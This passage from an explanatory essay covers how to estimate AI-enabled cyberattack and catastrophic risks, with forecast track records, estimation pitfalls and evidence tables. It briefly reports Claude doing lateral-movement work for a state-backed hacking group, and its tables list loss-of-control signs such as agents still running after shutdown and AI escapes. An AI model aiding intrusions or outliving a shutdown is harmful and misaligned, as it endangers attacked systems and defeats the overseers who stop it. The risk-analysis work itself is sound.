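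A rise in total cybercrime losses is weak evidence about AI, because forecasters expect losses to grow substantially even if AI progress is slow. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. FRI's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one in four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. About half of the increase expected in the rapid case is also expected in the slow one. Many forecasters named AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes, as a main driver of future losses. Those who predicted high losses also pointed to old systems that remain easy to attack.

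### Official assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, finds that AI is helping to make attacks faster and larger, but that its exact effect on their frequency is unknown. Better detection could also explain a rise in recorded attacks. The report warns that the risks it includes are not necessarily likely. It treats four futures for 2030 as plausible, ranging from stagnation to AI that exceeds human performance at mental work, so a single forecast for that year would be more certain than the evidence allows.

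American intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment in March 2026. AI, including its use in combat, is a major subtheme, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). A threat's prominence in the assessment shows that officials worry about it, but not how likely they think it is.

Forecasts from Britain's NCSC are easier to check because they use words with defined probabilities. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%. The NCSC's forecasts appear in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (24 January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (7 May 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides another check by comparing 421 volunteers' predictions with what happened.

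| Forecast | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More advanced uses of AI in hacking unlikely before 2025 | NCSC, 2024 | Apparently right, since the first detailed account of an agent-run campaign dates from 2025 |
| Minimal help with lateral movement over two years | NCSC, 2024 | Too low, because Claude did much of this work for a state-backed group in 2025 |
| Less time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, almost certain | NCSC, 2025 | Consistent with the PaperCut attacks |
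| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish unlikely to 2027 | NCSC, 2025 | No confirmed public case by early December 2026 |
| Top score of 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, by the end of 2025 | Median volunteer | Too low, at 82% |
| 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cyber risk rating from low to medium in 2025 | Median volunteer | It did |

Half of Epoch's volunteers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the group still underestimated how fast hacking scores would rise. Someone estimating AI's hacking ability should therefore allow for more improvement than they would naturally expect. This doesn't justify raising every other part of an estimate. The volunteers also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They predicted test scores better than real-world effects, partly because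 they had poorer data on those effects.

The NCSC's forecast about fully automated attacks could still prove wrong before the end of 2027. That alone would not discredit it, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

### Common errors

Using a test's success rate as a real-world probability can inflate an estimate. Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial range in three of ten attempts, so someone might replace the invented 2% chance of reaching control equipment with 30%. The expected number would rise from 0.1 to 1.5 events a year, and the chance of at least one to 78%. But nobody was defending the range, and the agent started inside the network. The result belongs in the estimate only after it is reduced to account for defenders. Tests can also understate the danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside researchers have reportedly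 drawn more hacking ability from some models than pre-release tests found.

The risk can be real even if no attack has been recorded. At the invented rate of 0.1 events a year, there is a 37% chance that ten years will pass without one. As a rule of thumb, a period without an attack is compatible with a yearly rate of up to three divided by the number of years. Ten years without an attack therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, and only if conditions stayed the same. Capable hacking agents have existed for about two years at most, so the absence of industrial disasters caused by them is almost no evidence by itself. The difficulty of defeating safety equipment is much better evidence for a low estimate.

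Multiplying guessed probabilities for many steps produces a number that looks precise but can change greatly when the guesses change slightly. Carlsmith split his argument about power-seeking AI into six claims, each conditional on the earlier ones, and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and five to the last raises the result to almost 13%, although few people can tell whether they are 65% or 75% confident in a claim. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The result can also be too low because a chain of steps covers only one way for the disaster to happen, and any other ways would add to the total probability.

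Sellers' claims can also bias an estimate, because security companies profit when customers expect more attacks and robot makers profit when customers expect fewer accidents. Discarding everything these companies publish would remove most of the evidence, so it is better to give more weight to the parts of their claims that outsiders can check. GreyNoise's count of compromised PaperCut servers is more useful for an estimate than Google's prediction of when fully autonomous attacks will arrive, because other researchers can scan for the same servers.

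People also often confuse likelihood with severity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the two separately. It finds strong evidence for AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud, while the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests and expert judgement. A severe outcome can justify precautions even if it is unlikely. For example, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a chemical release that kills 2,000 people works out to an average of two deaths a year. A government might reasonably spend more on preventing that than on protecting freezers because so many people could die, even if it doesn't expect the release to happen.

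### What should change an estimate

New evidence should raise an estimate only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, that criminals can already run a whole intrusion with no person involved. An independent laboratory then finds server logs that are eight times as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become eight to four, or about 67%. Twenty news articles about the same logs should barely change that figure.

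| Observation | Part of the estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Police find a terrorist group preparing agents for sabotage | Attempts | Up |
| An open-weight model takes over a hardened range | Attempts and entry | Up |
| Repeated scans find fewer exposed industrial controllers | Entry | Down |
| Organisations install urgent patches within hours | Entry | Down |
| An agent reaches control equipment while skilled defenders try to stop it | Control | Up |
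| Defenders catch agents early in repeated realistic tests | Control | Down |
| An intruder defeats the safety equipment at a working plant | Damage | Up |
| Operators restore service by hand in unannounced drills | Damage | Down |
| A flight record shows a drone finding and attacking a person nobody had picked | Use of autonomous weapons | Up |
| Investigators find agents that no person launched still running after a shutdown | Loss of control | Up |
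| New models report impossible tasks and stop, in unfamiliar tests | Loss of control | Down |

How much an observation should change the estimate depends on how many cases it covers. If an intruder defeated the safety equipment at one plant, that would show the step is possible, which matters a great deal if nobody has done it before. It would not show that other plants are equally vulnerable, because the intruder may have spent years studying the first.

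A rise in reported incidents may only mean that AI companies are searching their records more thoroughly. The number of escapes per million runs would be a better measure, as long as the companies keep the same definition of an escape and search equally hard each year.
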